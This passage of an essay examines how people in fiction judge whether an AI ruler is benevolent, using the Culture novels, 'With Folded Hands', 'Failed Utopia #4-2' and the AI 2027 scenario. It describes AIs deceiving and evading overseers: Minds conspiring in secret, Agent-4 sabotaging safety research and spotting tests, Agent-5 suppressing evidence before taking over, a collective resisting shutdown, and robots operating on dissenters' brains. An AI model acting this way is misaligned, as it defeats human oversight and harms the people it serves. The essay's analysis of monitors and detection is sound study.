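The same Minds use individual humans as bargaining chips. As Fetlińska recounts, the *Sleeper Service* agrees to help only if a man called Genar-Hofoen comes aboard to meet Dajeil, a lover he betrayed about forty years earlier. The ship feels partly responsible for what happened to them and wants them to reconcile. Its motive is kind, but Genar-Hofoen doesn't know that the meeting is a condition in a military negotiation.

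### How the Minds monitor one another

Humans are unlikely to catch a misbehaving Mind because they think too slowly. A drone in *Excession* can examine all its own systems, survey its surroundings and think at length in under two seconds, and a Mind is much faster than a drone. So it usually takes another Mind to notice that something is wrong. It might spot messages that contradict each other, or a ship that isn't where it should be. The larger ships are well placed to notice such things because, according to Banks, each of them knows everything that the Culture knows, though that can't include what Minds are hiding from each other.

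A Mind that suspects a conspiracy would want a second opinion, but the Mind it asks may be one of the conspirators. The *Shoot Them Later* and the *Serious Callers Only* therefore start by confiding only in a few Minds they trust.

If the suspicion proves correct, the other Minds usually respond with disapproval. The *Grey Area* is a ship that reads people's minds without permission, which other Minds find disgusting. They give it an obscene nickname and avoid its company, but they don't stop it. Humans have to rely on this taboo among the Minds for protection, because a person whose thoughts a Mind had read would feel nothing and never know.

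Other Minds may also send a ship to follow one whose behaviour worries them, but this doesn't always work. The *Sleeper Service* has a ship following it, yet spends decades secretly turning its own bulk into engines and warships. When it leaves, it goes too fast for the other ship to keep up. If it had been hostile, the others would have found out much too late. For a machine that is actually dangerous, the remaining options are redesign, exile and force.

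This mutual watching protects humans only if most Minds are benevolent, because the Minds watch for any Mind that departs from what the others consider decent. If most Minds regarded humans as livestock, the deviant would be a Mind that told people the truth, and the others would shun it, track it and eventually attack it. Humans would see the same general calm whether or not most Minds were benevolent.

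Suppose nine Minds decide by majority whether to restrain a tenth. If each of the nine has an independent 90% chance of being benevolent, the chance of a benevolent majority is about 99.9%. If each has a 40% chance, the chance of a benevolent majority falls to about 27%. So a majority vote is more reliable than a single Mind when each Mind is likely to be benevolent, and less reliable when each is unlikely to be.

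The Minds aren't independent, either, because they descend from earlier Minds and share a basic design. If all nine inherited their values from one ancestor with a 90% chance of being benevolent, the chance of a benevolent majority would also be 90%, which is no better than having one ruler.

Having many rulers also helps humans because a secret is harder to keep. If a thousand Minds shared a plan to exploit people, and each had an independent 1% chance of telling somebody, there would be about a 0.004% chance that they all kept quiet. After thousands of years without a leak, a citizen could reasonably conclude that no such plan existed. But if only five Minds were plotting, with the same 1% chance each, the plot would have about a 95% chance of staying secret, and the conspiracy in *Excession* was a small one. This reasoning also works only if some Minds disapprove of the plan, because if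 they all thought it was right to keep humans as livestock, none would have a reason to confess.

### A disaster the Culture admits

In *Look to Windward*, Special Circumstances tries to undermine the caste system of a species called the Chelgrians and accidentally starts a civil war. Publishers Weekly's review puts the death toll at five billion. The Culture admits responsibility.

Some Chelgrians want revenge. Members of their species who have Sublimed run a real afterlife for recorded minds, but refuse to admit the war dead until an equal number of Culture citizens have died. A grieving soldier called Quilan therefore goes to Masaq' Orbital to destroy the Mind at its hub. Kirkus Reviews gives the Orbital's population as about fifty billion, and according to *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a blog review, the resulting chaos would kill about a tenth of them. Those deaths, about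 five billion, would match the number of Chelgrian war dead.

The Hub Mind already knows about the plan and prevents the disaster. It was once a warship in the Idiran War, and it still grieves over the people it killed when it had to destroy inhabited Orbitals. At the end, it and Quilan, who no longer wants to live, choose to die together. Afterwards a Culture weapon hunts down leading plotters on the Chelgrian side and kills them horribly, presumably to discourage others from trying.

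The Culture's confession is some of the best evidence in the series that the Minds mean well, because a keeper would normally hide a mistake that killed five billion. If, to use invented numbers, a steward would admit to half of its disasters and a keeper to one in twenty, a steward would be ten times as likely to confess. That ratio would be closer to one if the truth was likely to come out anyway, because a keeper would then gain by confessing early.

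The admission is less useful to citizens for judging how often such things happen, because they know only about the disasters that the Culture has disclosed or outsiders have exposed. Banks told Roberts that the Chelgrian war goes into the Culture's statistics and makes later interventions more cautious, and that nobody can get it right every time. This is a sensible way to learn from errors, but if Special Circumstances started a war that nobody traced back to it, that war would be missing from any figures the public sees.

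### The case that the Culture is a dystopia

In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, the blogger Boris the Brave (2025) reads the series against Banks's intentions. Boris argues that most of the novels are told from the viewpoint of Culture members, so readers should believe general claims about the society only when the events confirm them.

Boris begins with the citizens, who seem suspiciously alike to him. Gurgeh is supposed to be an oddity, yet he shares nearly all the Culture's values. The Culture also seems to have no sociopaths, since it hires an outsider when it needs one. Boris thinks the Minds have either indoctrinated people very subtly or, more probably, altered their genes.

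He overstates the Culture's population when he says it is about a hundred thousand times Earth's. Thirty trillion is closer to four thousand times. Its people are also more varied than he allows. Banks mentions murderers and megalomaniacs, and says that Special Circumstances employs a few of the antisocial people who want to leave. Genar-Hofoen enjoys the company of the Affront so much that he wants to become one of them.

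But Banks gave some support to Boris's suspicion about genes. He told Roberts that humanity would probably have to change itself genetically to achieve anything like the Culture, perhaps by removing any genes for xenophobia. Since the Culture engineered blister-free skin, it probably engineered its people to be less hateful too. Whether this is sinister depends on who decided it and why, because parents might spare a child a violent temper out of love, while a keeper might do the same to get a docile population.

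Heath opens with a comparison that suggests another explanation. A friend once told him that the Culture is like the stray dogs of Thailand, which aren't a breed. If any dogs are released into the streets, within a few generations their descendants look like all the other strays. Societies that no longer have to worry about hunger or war might also grow alike without anybody planning it. The comparison answers the charge of manipulation better than the complaint about sameness, since the dogs still become alike without having a say in it.

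Boris then asks why nobody has overrun the Culture with children. Technology would let a fanatic raise an army of clones, so he concludes that something prevents this. Banks mentions only a convention that each person gives birth to one child. Since anyone can become female for a while, the convention keeps the population roughly level.

A convention alone seems too weak to limit population growth. If a thousand people ignored it, and their descendants did the same and doubled in number every thirty years, they would outnumber thirty trillion people in about 1,050 years. The Culture has lasted nine thousand years. But the children might not share their parents' enthusiasm, since they can leave home and meet other people. A growing sect would also need somewhere to live, and the Minds who build Orbitals could decline to build more for it. That is probably enough without forbidding anyone to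 have children. It is still a form of control over reproduction, but a fairly mild one, and most societies would want something similar.

His argument about the Minds is stronger. He notes that some Minds in *Excession* drift away from the Culture's values, and that the Culture destroys the few that go rogue. If Minds could reliably inspect one another, they would catch these cases before anything happened, so either they can't or they won't. The plot supports him, since the conspirators fool other Minds for a long time. Whether they can't or won't matters because Minds that refuse to read each other's thoughts out of respect for privacy might make an exception in an emergency, but Minds that can't would know little more about each other's intentions than humans do.

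Boris concludes that the founding Minds must have fixed the Culture's values and that the present ones keep order by surveillance and superior force. The novels and the essay partly support him. Banks says the society settled into a rough steady state thousands of years ago and should stay there for thousands of generations. But it has gone through long periods of living in virtual worlds or altering people's bodies, and its Minds disagreed so seriously about the Idiran War that part of the Culture left. The founders could have fixed a few basic values and left everything else open. Those values would then be very hard to change, which would mainly trouble citizens who didn't share them.

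He also finds it suspicious that the Culture refuses to Sublime when other advanced civilisations do. Banks told Roberts that the Culture considers it selfish to leave while it could stay and help others. That is a respectable reason, but a ruler that enjoyed running things would also want to stay.

Finally, Boris calls Special Circumstances a sham, since a Mind could build an artificial body that would do the job better than any human agent. This doesn't fit *The Player of Games* very well. Gurgeh humiliates the Empire because he is a living player who has beaten its best people at the game they live by, and a disguised machine would have ruined the effect if anyone had discovered it. In other novels it is less clear why the Minds need people.

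The original post also cited as evidence a ship called the *Absconding with Style*. A reader couldn't find it in the books and asked about it. Boris replied that an AI had made it up while he was refreshing his memory of *Excession*, and that he had deleted the line. The rest of his case doesn't depend on the ship, but the name sounds just like one of Banks's, and anyone who hadn't read the novel recently would have had no reason to doubt it.

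### Replies to the dystopian reading

The right to leave, which Lars did not have in Equestria, is the most practical answer to Boris. Leach discusses Linter, a Culture agent in the novella "The State of the Art" who decides to stay on twentieth-century Earth. His ship thinks this is a mistake, but it can't honestly conclude that he is mad, so it does what he asks.

If people can leave the Culture and few do, that is evidence that they like their lives. The evidence would be weak if they had never seen anything else, and Boris thinks they don't realise they are trapped. But up to a tenth of the population may be travelling at any time, and the Culture has neighbours that its Minds did not create. The composer Ziller, a Chelgrian who lives on Masaq', is allowed to be rude about his hosts and often is. A bigger difficulty is that people who leave lose the Culture's technology, so some may stay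 simply for its medicine.

Citizens also disagree in public. A reader replying to Boris recalls two groups in *Look to Windward* who have argued for centuries over a giant cable-car system. The split over the Idiran War is much better evidence that citizens can dissent freely, because it concerned the most important decision the Culture ever made and the minority left peacefully.

Other readers mention the Special Circumstances agents who lose faith in their work, who could be evidence on either side. Balveda and Linter count against Boris's picture of a manipulated population, because a society that thoroughly controlled its people's opinions shouldn't keep producing disillusioned agents. But they have also seen more of the Culture's conduct than almost anyone else, and it troubles them. Norman is more hopeful about this habit of self-criticism. He accepts that the Culture's structure could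 serve an empire as easily as a utopia, but thinks constant self-examination keeps it from serving an empire.

Banks certainly meant the Culture to be good. He told Roberts that he had tried hard in *Consider Phlebas* to make it look like the villain at first, but that his own sympathies were plain: "La Culture: c'est moi." This is a strong argument for reading the Culture as good. Because an author can decide that his machines are benevolent, readers who learn what Banks intended can settle their doubts about the machines' motives in a way that Gurgeh and other citizens cannot.

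Even with that settled, some people would not want to live in the Culture. Its citizens have comfort and affection, but the Minds make most of the decisions that matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, objects to the Minds for roughly this reason, although many people in the AI industry admire the novels. Banks acknowledged the problem in an appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, where he wrote that the one desire the Culture couldn't satisfy from within itself was the urge not to feel useless. Contact's good works are supposed to satisfy it, but mostly at second hand, since few citizens ever join. Gurgeh is one of the few who get to be useful directly. He helps to bring down an empire, which almost nobody else could have done, but he learns what he was doing only afterward.

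## What the stories assume about telling a good ruler from a false one

Across these stories, characters check a ruler in seven ways: they inspect its design, ask it questions, study its record, consult other AIs, watch how it treats outsiders, listen to the people it rules, and try leaving or switching it off. Most people in the stories have fewer options than a citizen of the Culture, who can complain about one Mind to another, look at how the Minds treat foreigners, or leave.

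These checks depend on one another more than is obvious from the four main works. This dependence is clearer in three other works: two short stories and a forecast written as a story.

### Happiness by surgery

Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands" in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, three years before "The Evitable Conflict", and Silverberg (1968) reprinted it in his anthology *Men and Machines*. The main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. He finds a new shop full of sleek black robots called humanoids, whose Prime Directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. A single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all. The humanoids give Underhill's wife a free trial, and soon they are cooking, cleaning, teaching his daughter music and rebuilding the house with doors he can't open himself.

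The humanoids tell Underhill that they have eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets. Sledge, Underhill's lodger, knows how they did it. He invented the humanoids after weapons based on his discovery ruined Wing IV, and he assumed that nearly everybody would be grateful for them. Then a man broke into his office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids took the man to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, the man had a silly grin, didn't remember the attack and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids. They told Sledge that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy.

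Sledge toured the planet and found people with nothing to do. The humanoids had banned science and most active sports as too dangerous, and kept anything lethal out of reach in case somebody attempted suicide. He tried to change the Prime Directive, but he had built the central brain to protect the directive from all human interference, including his own. He and Underhill secretly build a weapon to destroy the brain from a distance, but it has no effect. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and no longer thinks he invented them. Underhill hastily announces that he is perfectly happy too and adds, "You won't have to operate on me," in a passage quoted by the publisher Galaxy Press.

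After that, nobody can learn much from what people say about the humanoids. Someone who claims to be content may like his life, may have had an operation, or may be afraid of having one. If even a good ruler would leave 2% of people dissatisfied, the chance that a thousand people picked at random would all say they were happy is about two in a billion, so complete agreement would still be strong evidence that something was silencing the unhappy. But the humanoids could avoid creating that evidence by leaving twenty dissatisfied people in every thousand alone.

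The humanoids are honest about their motive. Monsen (2007), reviewing Williamson's later novel about them, *The Humanoids*, describes robots that stifle freedom "out of pure concern". According to Galaxy Press, Williamson traced the original story's emotional force to his childhood on an isolated frontier, where people tried to protect him from every hazard. Unlike the humanoids' subjects, children grow up and can tell their parents they were overprotective. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, uses the story as an example of how science fiction writers answer one another. It can easily be read as an answer to Asimov, whose First Law also forbids robots to let people come to harm.

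### A ruler that dies when enough people ask

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell, younger and with a fingertip he lost years ago restored. An impossibly beautiful woman is with him, as is a withered figure that turns out to be an AI. Its maker wanted it to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions to follow, including never wanting to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. It then grew to its full power in about three hours.

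The AI decided that men and women could never make each other as happy as designed partners could. It has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else, and created new companions for both. Stephen won't see his wife or daughter for decades. The AI is frank about all of this. It knows how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen the result, but its maker didn't program it to care.

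When Stephen asks the AI to die, it explains that one of the precautions requires it to die once 90% of humanity has asked it to, and that 89.8% have done so. With about 6.8 billion people alive in 2009, the missing 0.2% would be roughly 14 million. Moments later the AI vanishes, though everything it has done remains.

This rule is attractive because people don't have to understand the AI to use it. They only have to know whether they want it gone. But a ruler that 85% of people hated could stay in power forever, and the AI counts the requests itself. By the time people object, it has also divided humanity between two planets.

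The rule would be useless against the humanoids, who would only have to operate on enough people to keep the figure below 90%. CelestAI could probably keep it there by talking to people. A shutdown rule based on what people want works only if the ruler can't change what they want, so this rule depends on the precautions against lying and tampering with minds.

### Good behaviour with a time limit

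In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) give their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive, with two endings, "slowdown" and "race". In both, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains Agent-4, an AI that wants to succeed at its tasks and gain knowledge and influence. Agent-4 is honest where its trainers can check, and it cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about the preferences of insects.

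A weaker AI, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4 and finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some AI safety research when random noise is added to them. Noise should make them worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 may have been sabotaging the research. Probes designed to detect thoughts about deception also keep triggering, though they are known to give false alarms. OpenBrain's oversight committee considers taking Agent-4 out of use, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

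Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure that evidence never appears. By mid-2028 it is managing the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs to it, and those who predicted disaster are mocked. It also makes a deal with the Chinese AI. In mid-2030, an AI called Consensus-1 finds that humans are in the way of its factories and solar panels. It kills nearly everybody with biological weapons, and robots scan the victims' brains for storage.

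Until then, as *AI 2027* puts it, people's trust grows with every week that passes without dramatic treachery. This is partly reasonable. People might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI is a steward, a 25% chance that it is a patient schemer, and a 25% chance that it is a hasty schemer with a 5% chance of giving itself away each week. A quiet year would almost rule out the hasty schemer, raising the chance of a steward to about 65% and the chance of a patient schemer to about 33%. More quiet years could never raise the chance of a steward above 67%, because a patient schemer would be just as quiet.

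### The checks compared

In the table below, "available" means at least one human can learn something from the check, or can use the exit or off switch. "Blocked" means the ruler prevents the check or makes its result worthless, or people have no opportunity to try it. "Untried" means people could try it but don't. Asimov's Machines rule everyone, so the table counts their opponents as outsiders. In "With Folded Hands," the outsiders are the owners who refuse to sign their property over to the humanoids.

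| Work | Inspect its design | Ask it | Study its record | Consult other AIs | Watch its treatment of outsiders | Hear from the ruled | Leave or switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Blocked | Blocked | Available | Untried | Available | Available | Untried |
| *Prime Intellect* | Available | Available | Available | Blocked | Available | Available | Available |
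| *Friendship is Optimal* | Available | Available | Available | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Culture novels | Blocked | Available | Available | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| "With Folded Hands" | Available | Available | Available | Blocked | Available | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Failed Utopia #4-2" | Untried | Available | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Available | Available |
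| *AI 2027*, race ending | Available | Blocked | Available | Available | Untried | Available | Untried |

In six of the seven works, people can study the ruler's record, but they seldom learn much from it, because a ruler usually has reason to behave well whether or not it is benevolent. In "Failed Utopia #4-2", the AI had hardly any power until the last three hours, so its record could only have shown how it behaved while it was weak.

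Most of the rulers answer questions, and some are very candid. When Underhill sarcastically suggests that his son could have wooden blocks, a humanoid explains that they are dangerously hard and offers plastic ones. CelestAI tells Lars how narrowly she defines coercion. People in these stories often know a good deal about their ruler but can't do anything about it. Asimov's Machine refuses to explain itself, but Byerley at least knows that it has refused. Agent-4 gives OpenBrain's staff needlessly confusing explanations and pretends that its research is too complicated for humans, so they can't easily tell whether it is being evasive or the subject is really that hard.

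How a ruler treats outsiders is probably the best indication of how it will treat its own people once it has no use for them. Prime Intellect and CelestAI both treat humans well while getting rid of aliens, and their rules protect humans whether or not humans are useful. People in *AI 2027* lack that protection, and nobody looks for anyone the AI could mistreat without risk to itself. There may be no such people at first, since the AI needs almost everyone's goodwill then.

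Characters get real help from other AIs in only two of the works. In *Excession*, some of the Culture's ships uncover the conspiracy, and in *AI 2027*, Agent-3 catches Agent-4. But an AI that discovers the truth may not tell people. The Chinese AI in *AI 2027* understands Agent-5 perfectly, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place, and it uses that understanding to negotiate.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that individuals need loyal AIs running on their own machines. In a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending humanity never figures out how to make such AIs. He has a point, since people who could make a reliably loyal AI would already have solved most of their problem. But a monitor can be useful without being trustworthy in general, as long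 as it has no reason to protect the AI it is monitoring. Agent-3, for example, isn't reliably honest, but it still reports Agent-4.

Some of the untried checks look easy. In "The Evitable Conflict", four Machines run the economy, and Byerley could have asked one of them to examine another's odd results, but nobody does. The Machines might all give the same answer, since they come from the same company. Switching the ruler off is riskier. Byerley fears war, and OpenBrain's committee fears losing to China. According to *AI 2027*, people could probably still have shut Agent-5 down in December 2027, but by then they no longer wanted to.

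Prime Intellect and the Culture score equally well in the table, which is misleading. Most of the checks on Prime Intellect are available only to Lawrence, whereas trillions of people can examine the Culture's record or leave the Culture.

### A single, fixed motive

Almost everyone who asks what the ruler wants expects one answer that will stay true. The humanoids have the Prime Directive, CelestAI has friendship and ponies, and Calvin thinks the Machines follow a single law about humanity. If a ruler's motive is fixed, one good enough inspection would settle the matter permanently.

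*AI 2027* breaks this pattern most clearly. Agent-4 comes out of training with a mix of drives, such as writing working code, satisfying its curiosity and gaining power. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, but the collective of 300,000 wants to preserve itself. Agent-4 itself isn't sure which of its preferences are its real goals.

The AI's motives also changed during training. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how an AI might start gathering information and flattering people to be a better assistant, and end up wanting to do both for their own sake. It might still call itself honest because it has gradually decided that a convenient turn of phrase doesn't count as a lie.

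Two of the main works also depart from the assumption. Prime Intellect's Laws stay the same, but its idea of a human being changes, which steadily weakens its commitment to the world it has made. The Culture has many Minds with different motives, and one of them, the *Attitude Adjuster*, regrets helping to start a war.

If a ruler's motives can change, an inspection goes out of date. Suppose a perfect inspection shows that a machine is a steward today, but each year it has a 1% chance of permanently turning into something else. By the time someone born on the day of the inspection turns seventy, the chance that the machine is still a steward is about 49.5%. People would need to keep inspecting it and have a way to remove it if it failed. Removal is much harder to arrange once the machine runs everything.

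A machine with mixed motives may not be simply a steward or a keeper. It might really want people to be healthy and also want them to stay ignorant, so a good record in medicine would be weak evidence that its history books are true. People regularly deal with mixed motives in human politicians. They elect a president without first establishing the president's one true goal, and they limit the damage by holding another election a few years later.

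The simpler assumption, that a ruler has a single coherent aim, may still be right in some cases. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has conflicting drives but eventually gives its successor a single goal. If capable machines tend to resolve conflicts among their own motives, the assumption could be wrong about a young ruler and right about a mature one. The best time to check would then be early, while a machine's conflicting drives still make it act inconsistently, which is when Agent-4 gets caught.

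### A ruler that never slips

Calvin assumes that the Machines are too good at their job to produce surplus steel by accident. CelestAI never gets caught in a contradiction that would ruin her, and Agent-5 suppresses awkward evidence before anyone sees it. Writers have a practical reason to make rulers this competent, because a serious enough mistake would end the humans' doubt about them.

But hiding a motive is hard even for a very clever machine, because it has to anticipate every comparison somebody might make. The man who tries to kill Sledge crosses mountains and lava and reaches his office under a screen of fine wire, and the humanoids don't notice him until he fires. Some of the conspirators in *Excession* are as intelligent as the ships that expose them. Agent-4 recognises when its overseers are testing it, because the tests are shorter and simpler than its normal work, but the noise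 experiment still gives it away.

That experiment is a particularly good check because the people running it don't have to understand Agent-4's thoughts or believe anything it says. They only have to notice that it works better when they interfere with it. The result still doesn't prove that Agent-4 is sabotaging the research, since odd results are common in work on AI.

Suppose the committee starts with a 1% chance that Agent-4 is scheming, then learns of three warning signs: the noise result, the probes, and worrying behaviour when testers try to provoke it. If each sign is five times as likely from a scheming AI as from a harmless one, and the signs are independent, the chance rises to about 56%. If one harmless quirk could produce all three, they might together be only ten times as likely from a scheming AI, which would raise the chance to about 9%. Reasonable people could disagree about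 which calculation is right, and the committee splits 6–4. Even a 9% chance of a hostile superhuman AI seems a good reason to stop, but the members who vote to continue also have to consider what China will do.

If a false ruler made even very rare mistakes, time would help its subjects find it out. Suppose it does a million visible things a day, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing that it is false. Over ten years, there is about a 97% chance that it slips at least once. But if people recognise only one slip in a hundred, the chance that they catch one falls to less than 4%. The number of people looking therefore matters a great deal, and several of these rulers reduce it. The Machines push their critics out of important jobs, if Calvin is right, and the humanoids remove "dangerous purposes" from their opponents' minds.

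Buterin's main objection to the race ending is that the AI succeeds too easily. He thinks that if people constantly sequenced the viruses around them, they would detect a quietly spreading biological weapon, even one that combined several individually harmless agents. A world that can build nanobots by 2030 should also be able to build these defences. This criticism is fair if people control the sensors, but by 2030 in the race ending the AIs have captured the political institutions. They could presumably control the sensors too, and keep any alarm from reaching the public.

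If we stop assuming that AI rulers are competent, innocent ones also look worse. A ruler that can make mistakes will sometimes cause a cave-in or give two different answers to the same question, and a suspicious person will take this as evidence of a plot. Byerley would have to seriously consider that the Machines might be benevolent but occasionally wrong about steel, a possibility that Calvin's theory depends on ruling out.

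### Somebody who knows the answer

Most of these works have a narrator who can tell readers what the ruler really is. The drone that narrates *The Player of Games* admits to readers what it hid from Gurgeh, and Iceman's narrator follows CelestAI to other galaxies. After the committee's vote, *AI 2027* says outright of the warnings about Agent-4, "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work," which the committee did not know for certain when it voted.

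Readers who know the race ending of "AI 2027" find the committee's decision to keep using Agent-4 foolish, because the warning signs in the noise experiment and the probes look obvious in hindsight. But the committee would have received much the same memo if Agent-4 had been harmless and the probes faulty. In that case, shutting Agent-4 down might have given China the lead because of a false alarm. "AI 2027" has no ending in which this happens. Agent-4 is misaligned in the slowdown ending as well, so the worried researchers are right in both endings.

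Sometimes a character, rather than the narrator, tells readers that the ruler is good, and the character's word is weaker evidence than it looks. When Stephen Grass asks why he should believe the AI's story, it tells him to look at his finger. The restored fingertip shows that the AI is powerful, but a lying AI could be just as powerful. The AI also assures him that its maker designed it never to want to lie, but a liar would say the same. The woman in the cell supports its account, but she is five minutes old and everything she knows presumably came from the AI. Readers believe the AI mainly because the story is very short and nobody in it suggests another explanation.

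Underhill is more careful. He has heard many tall stories from his wife's lodgers, and he privately counts the impossible things each of them says. Sledge's count is high, especially after he describes a universal force called rhodomagnetism. The next morning a humanoid comes to Underhill's office and mentions that it is rhodomagnetic, and Underhill realises that he was wrong to count some of Sledge's claims as impossible. He later watches Sledge open the humanoids' locks with a small piece of palladium.

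This is real evidence, because Underhill didn't get it from Sledge's word alone. It shows that Sledge knows the technology, though not that everything he says about Wing IV is true. By the end, after the humanoids have operated on him, Sledge cheerfully denies the most important part of his story. Underhill has to decide whether to believe this denial or what Sledge told him earlier, when he was frightened. Having seen what happened in between, he sensibly believes the earlier account. A neighbour who met Sledge only after the operation would probably conclude that he had once been ill and the humanoids had cured him.

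"The Evitable Conflict" and the last chapter of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* are exceptions because they give readers only a character's opinion. If the other stories did the same, readers would have to judge the characters' decisions by what the characters knew at the time. The vote to keep using Agent-4 might still look reckless, but readers would have to argue this from the odds and the stakes.

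Without a truthful narrator, writers would also lose a way to show readers the harm that misjudging the ruler would do, which the characters can't see. If Iceman had never shown what CelestAI does to the aliens, readers couldn't have weighed the aliens' deaths against David's happiness, and most would never have thought of them.

Learning the truth about a ruler would also leave some doubts unresolved. In "Failed Utopia #4-2" the AI tells Stephen what it wants, what it has done and why he will hate it, and readers have no reason to think it is hiding anything. Some of the story's first readers still thought life on Mars sounded rather good.

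## How writers on AI alignment have used the stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, calls the Culture the science-fiction utopia to beat and accepts that the machines in it, the Minds, mean well. He still thinks the Minds are what is most wrong with the Culture, because they take the leading part in history away from human beings. He wrote this a few weeks before publishing "Failed Utopia #4-2", in which people are treated far worse.

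### The lion in the story

Yudkowsky starts with smaller complaints. The Culture has very complicated games, but they have no lasting consequences. When people want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. They don't seem to get any cleverer with age, and after about four hundred years they generally choose to die. He would expect people with so much time to grow gradually into Minds.

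Yudkowsky explains his main complaint by comparing the Culture with Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help the talking lion Aslan defeat the White Witch. Aslan hardly needs them, since he musters the army before they arrive and defeats the Witch himself. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan, and that the Minds play Aslan's role in the Culture.

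Yudkowsky then asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer a world with the same technology, health, wealth and freedom but no Minds. An imaginary fan objects that nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything they provide. Yudkowsky replies that the fan has then admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil.

That answer overlooks people who would like having Minds around. One commenter on the essay said he would definitely want superintelligences nearby, if only for variety, and that he wasn't going to be the main character anyway. He has a point, since almost nobody in a world of several billion people decides how history goes. The Minds take from an ordinary person a tiny share in a decision that humanity used to make collectively, and people will disagree about how much that share is worth.

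Banks defends the Culture's easy life by pointing to its good works abroad. Yudkowsky finds this defence unstable, because if the citizens' lives are good, they need no further justification, and if they aren't, somebody should change them. He also argues that rescuing people can't be what gives life its meaning, because one day there will be nobody left to rescue. The Minds could do the rescuing faster and can manage without the humans, but "the humans need to be needed".

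### A first superintelligence that is not a person

Yudkowsky would like existing people to grow up slowly, at whatever pace makes for a good life, and then decide what sort of beings to create next. He isn't asking for a permanent ban on minds greater than ours. New people might start out as Minds, or have emotions that let them live happily beside one.

To keep that choice open, he wants the first superintelligence to be a machine whose makers know that it has no experiences. He had already argued that a very capable AI might model people in such detail that the models became conscious, and that programmers would need a reliable way to identify some computations as not being people. Such a method looks hard to find, and he thinks it is probably easier to build a single powerful machine that isn't conscious, though he admits to some confusion on the subject. Creating a new kind of conscious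 mind also can't be undone. It might decide for everyone alive that humanity has handed the future to a successor, and he doesn't believe he has the right to make that decision alone.

The proposal deals with how people ought to treat a machine, which depends partly on whether it has experiences, but doesn't help them find out what the machine is aiming at. CelestAI could get Lars drunk without having any feelings. The proposal may not save humanity's leading role either, because that depends on who makes the decisions. Nothing in "The Evitable Conflict" requires the Machines to feel anything, yet Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say. To preserve that role, an unconscious superintelligence would have to leave decisions to people, and they would have to be able to tell that it was doing so.

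One reader asked how Yudkowsky would stop a single human from becoming a Mind before everybody else, since among six billion people somebody's ideal pace will be very fast. Yudkowsky replied that time needn't run at the same speed for everyone. A central system could isolate people who grow too quickly, or slow them down. For example, if a woman grows ten times as much as her neighbours in each year she experiences, the system could run her mind at a tenth of the normal speed. She would then keep level with them, but she would experience only ten years for every hundred of theirs.

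Another commenter objected that people care a lot about how fast they run, and that different speeds would split society into groups who could hardly talk to each other. Whatever sets the speeds also controls how much life everyone gets, so a plan for avoiding rulers ends up with something much like one. The old doubt about its conduct remains too, because the slowed woman can check her own speed only if she can see a clock outside that she can trust.

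### Whether the humans need the Minds

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had misread the novels. One argued that the Culture's humans do need the Minds, to protect them from people willing to overturn an arrangement that suits everyone else. Such people will always exist, the reader said, and those seeking military glory have wrecked one civilisation after another.

Byerley defends the Machines on much the same grounds. The argument shows that people may need somebody strong to keep the peace, but fear of warlords doesn't justify everything the Minds do, which includes running the habitats, designing their own successors and deciding which foreign governments to undermine. It also doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint that citizens have nothing important to do, since that can be true even when they are perfectly safe.

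The same commenter suggested that the Minds might have an economic reason to keep humans. A country that is worse at making everything can still trade profitably with a better one by concentrating on whatever it is least bad at. A second commenter replied with an example in which one unit of resources supports either a Mind, which can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, or a human, who can make one widget or one gadget. A Mind and a human together can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, while two Minds can produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. So trade protects the weaker partner only while the stronger one can't take over the resources that keep the weaker one alive. Banks avoids the problem by giving the Culture practically unlimited energy and raw materials, so his humans are safe partly because supporting them takes almost nothing away from the Minds.

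A better reply comes from *Look to Windward*. A commenter recalled that the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement, just as a helicopter doesn't spoil a mountain for climbers. Someone else pointed out that people still hold chess tournaments. This reply works well for music and sport, where the effort is a large part of the point, but less well for deciding what to do about a neighbouring empire. If a Mind would decide better, a human who insists on deciding puts strangers at risk just to make the decision personally.

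### CelestAI on a scale of futures

Yudkowsky used Banks's fiction to ask what is missing from a good future. CelestAI has become shorthand for a future that has gone badly wrong but is still far better than extinction. The usual example of an AI that causes extinction is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips because nobody gave it a reason to value anything else.

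A name for the middle of the scale is useful because people tend to forget it. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* criticises presenting only two possibilities, a misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe and an aligned one that makes everything fine. It argues that even an AI that does what people want would leave work to do on moral progress, on preventing terrible conflicts and on the welfare of digital minds. CelestAI fits neither possibility. Her makers got most of her goal right, but because of the part they got wrong, she killed every alien she judged not to be human.

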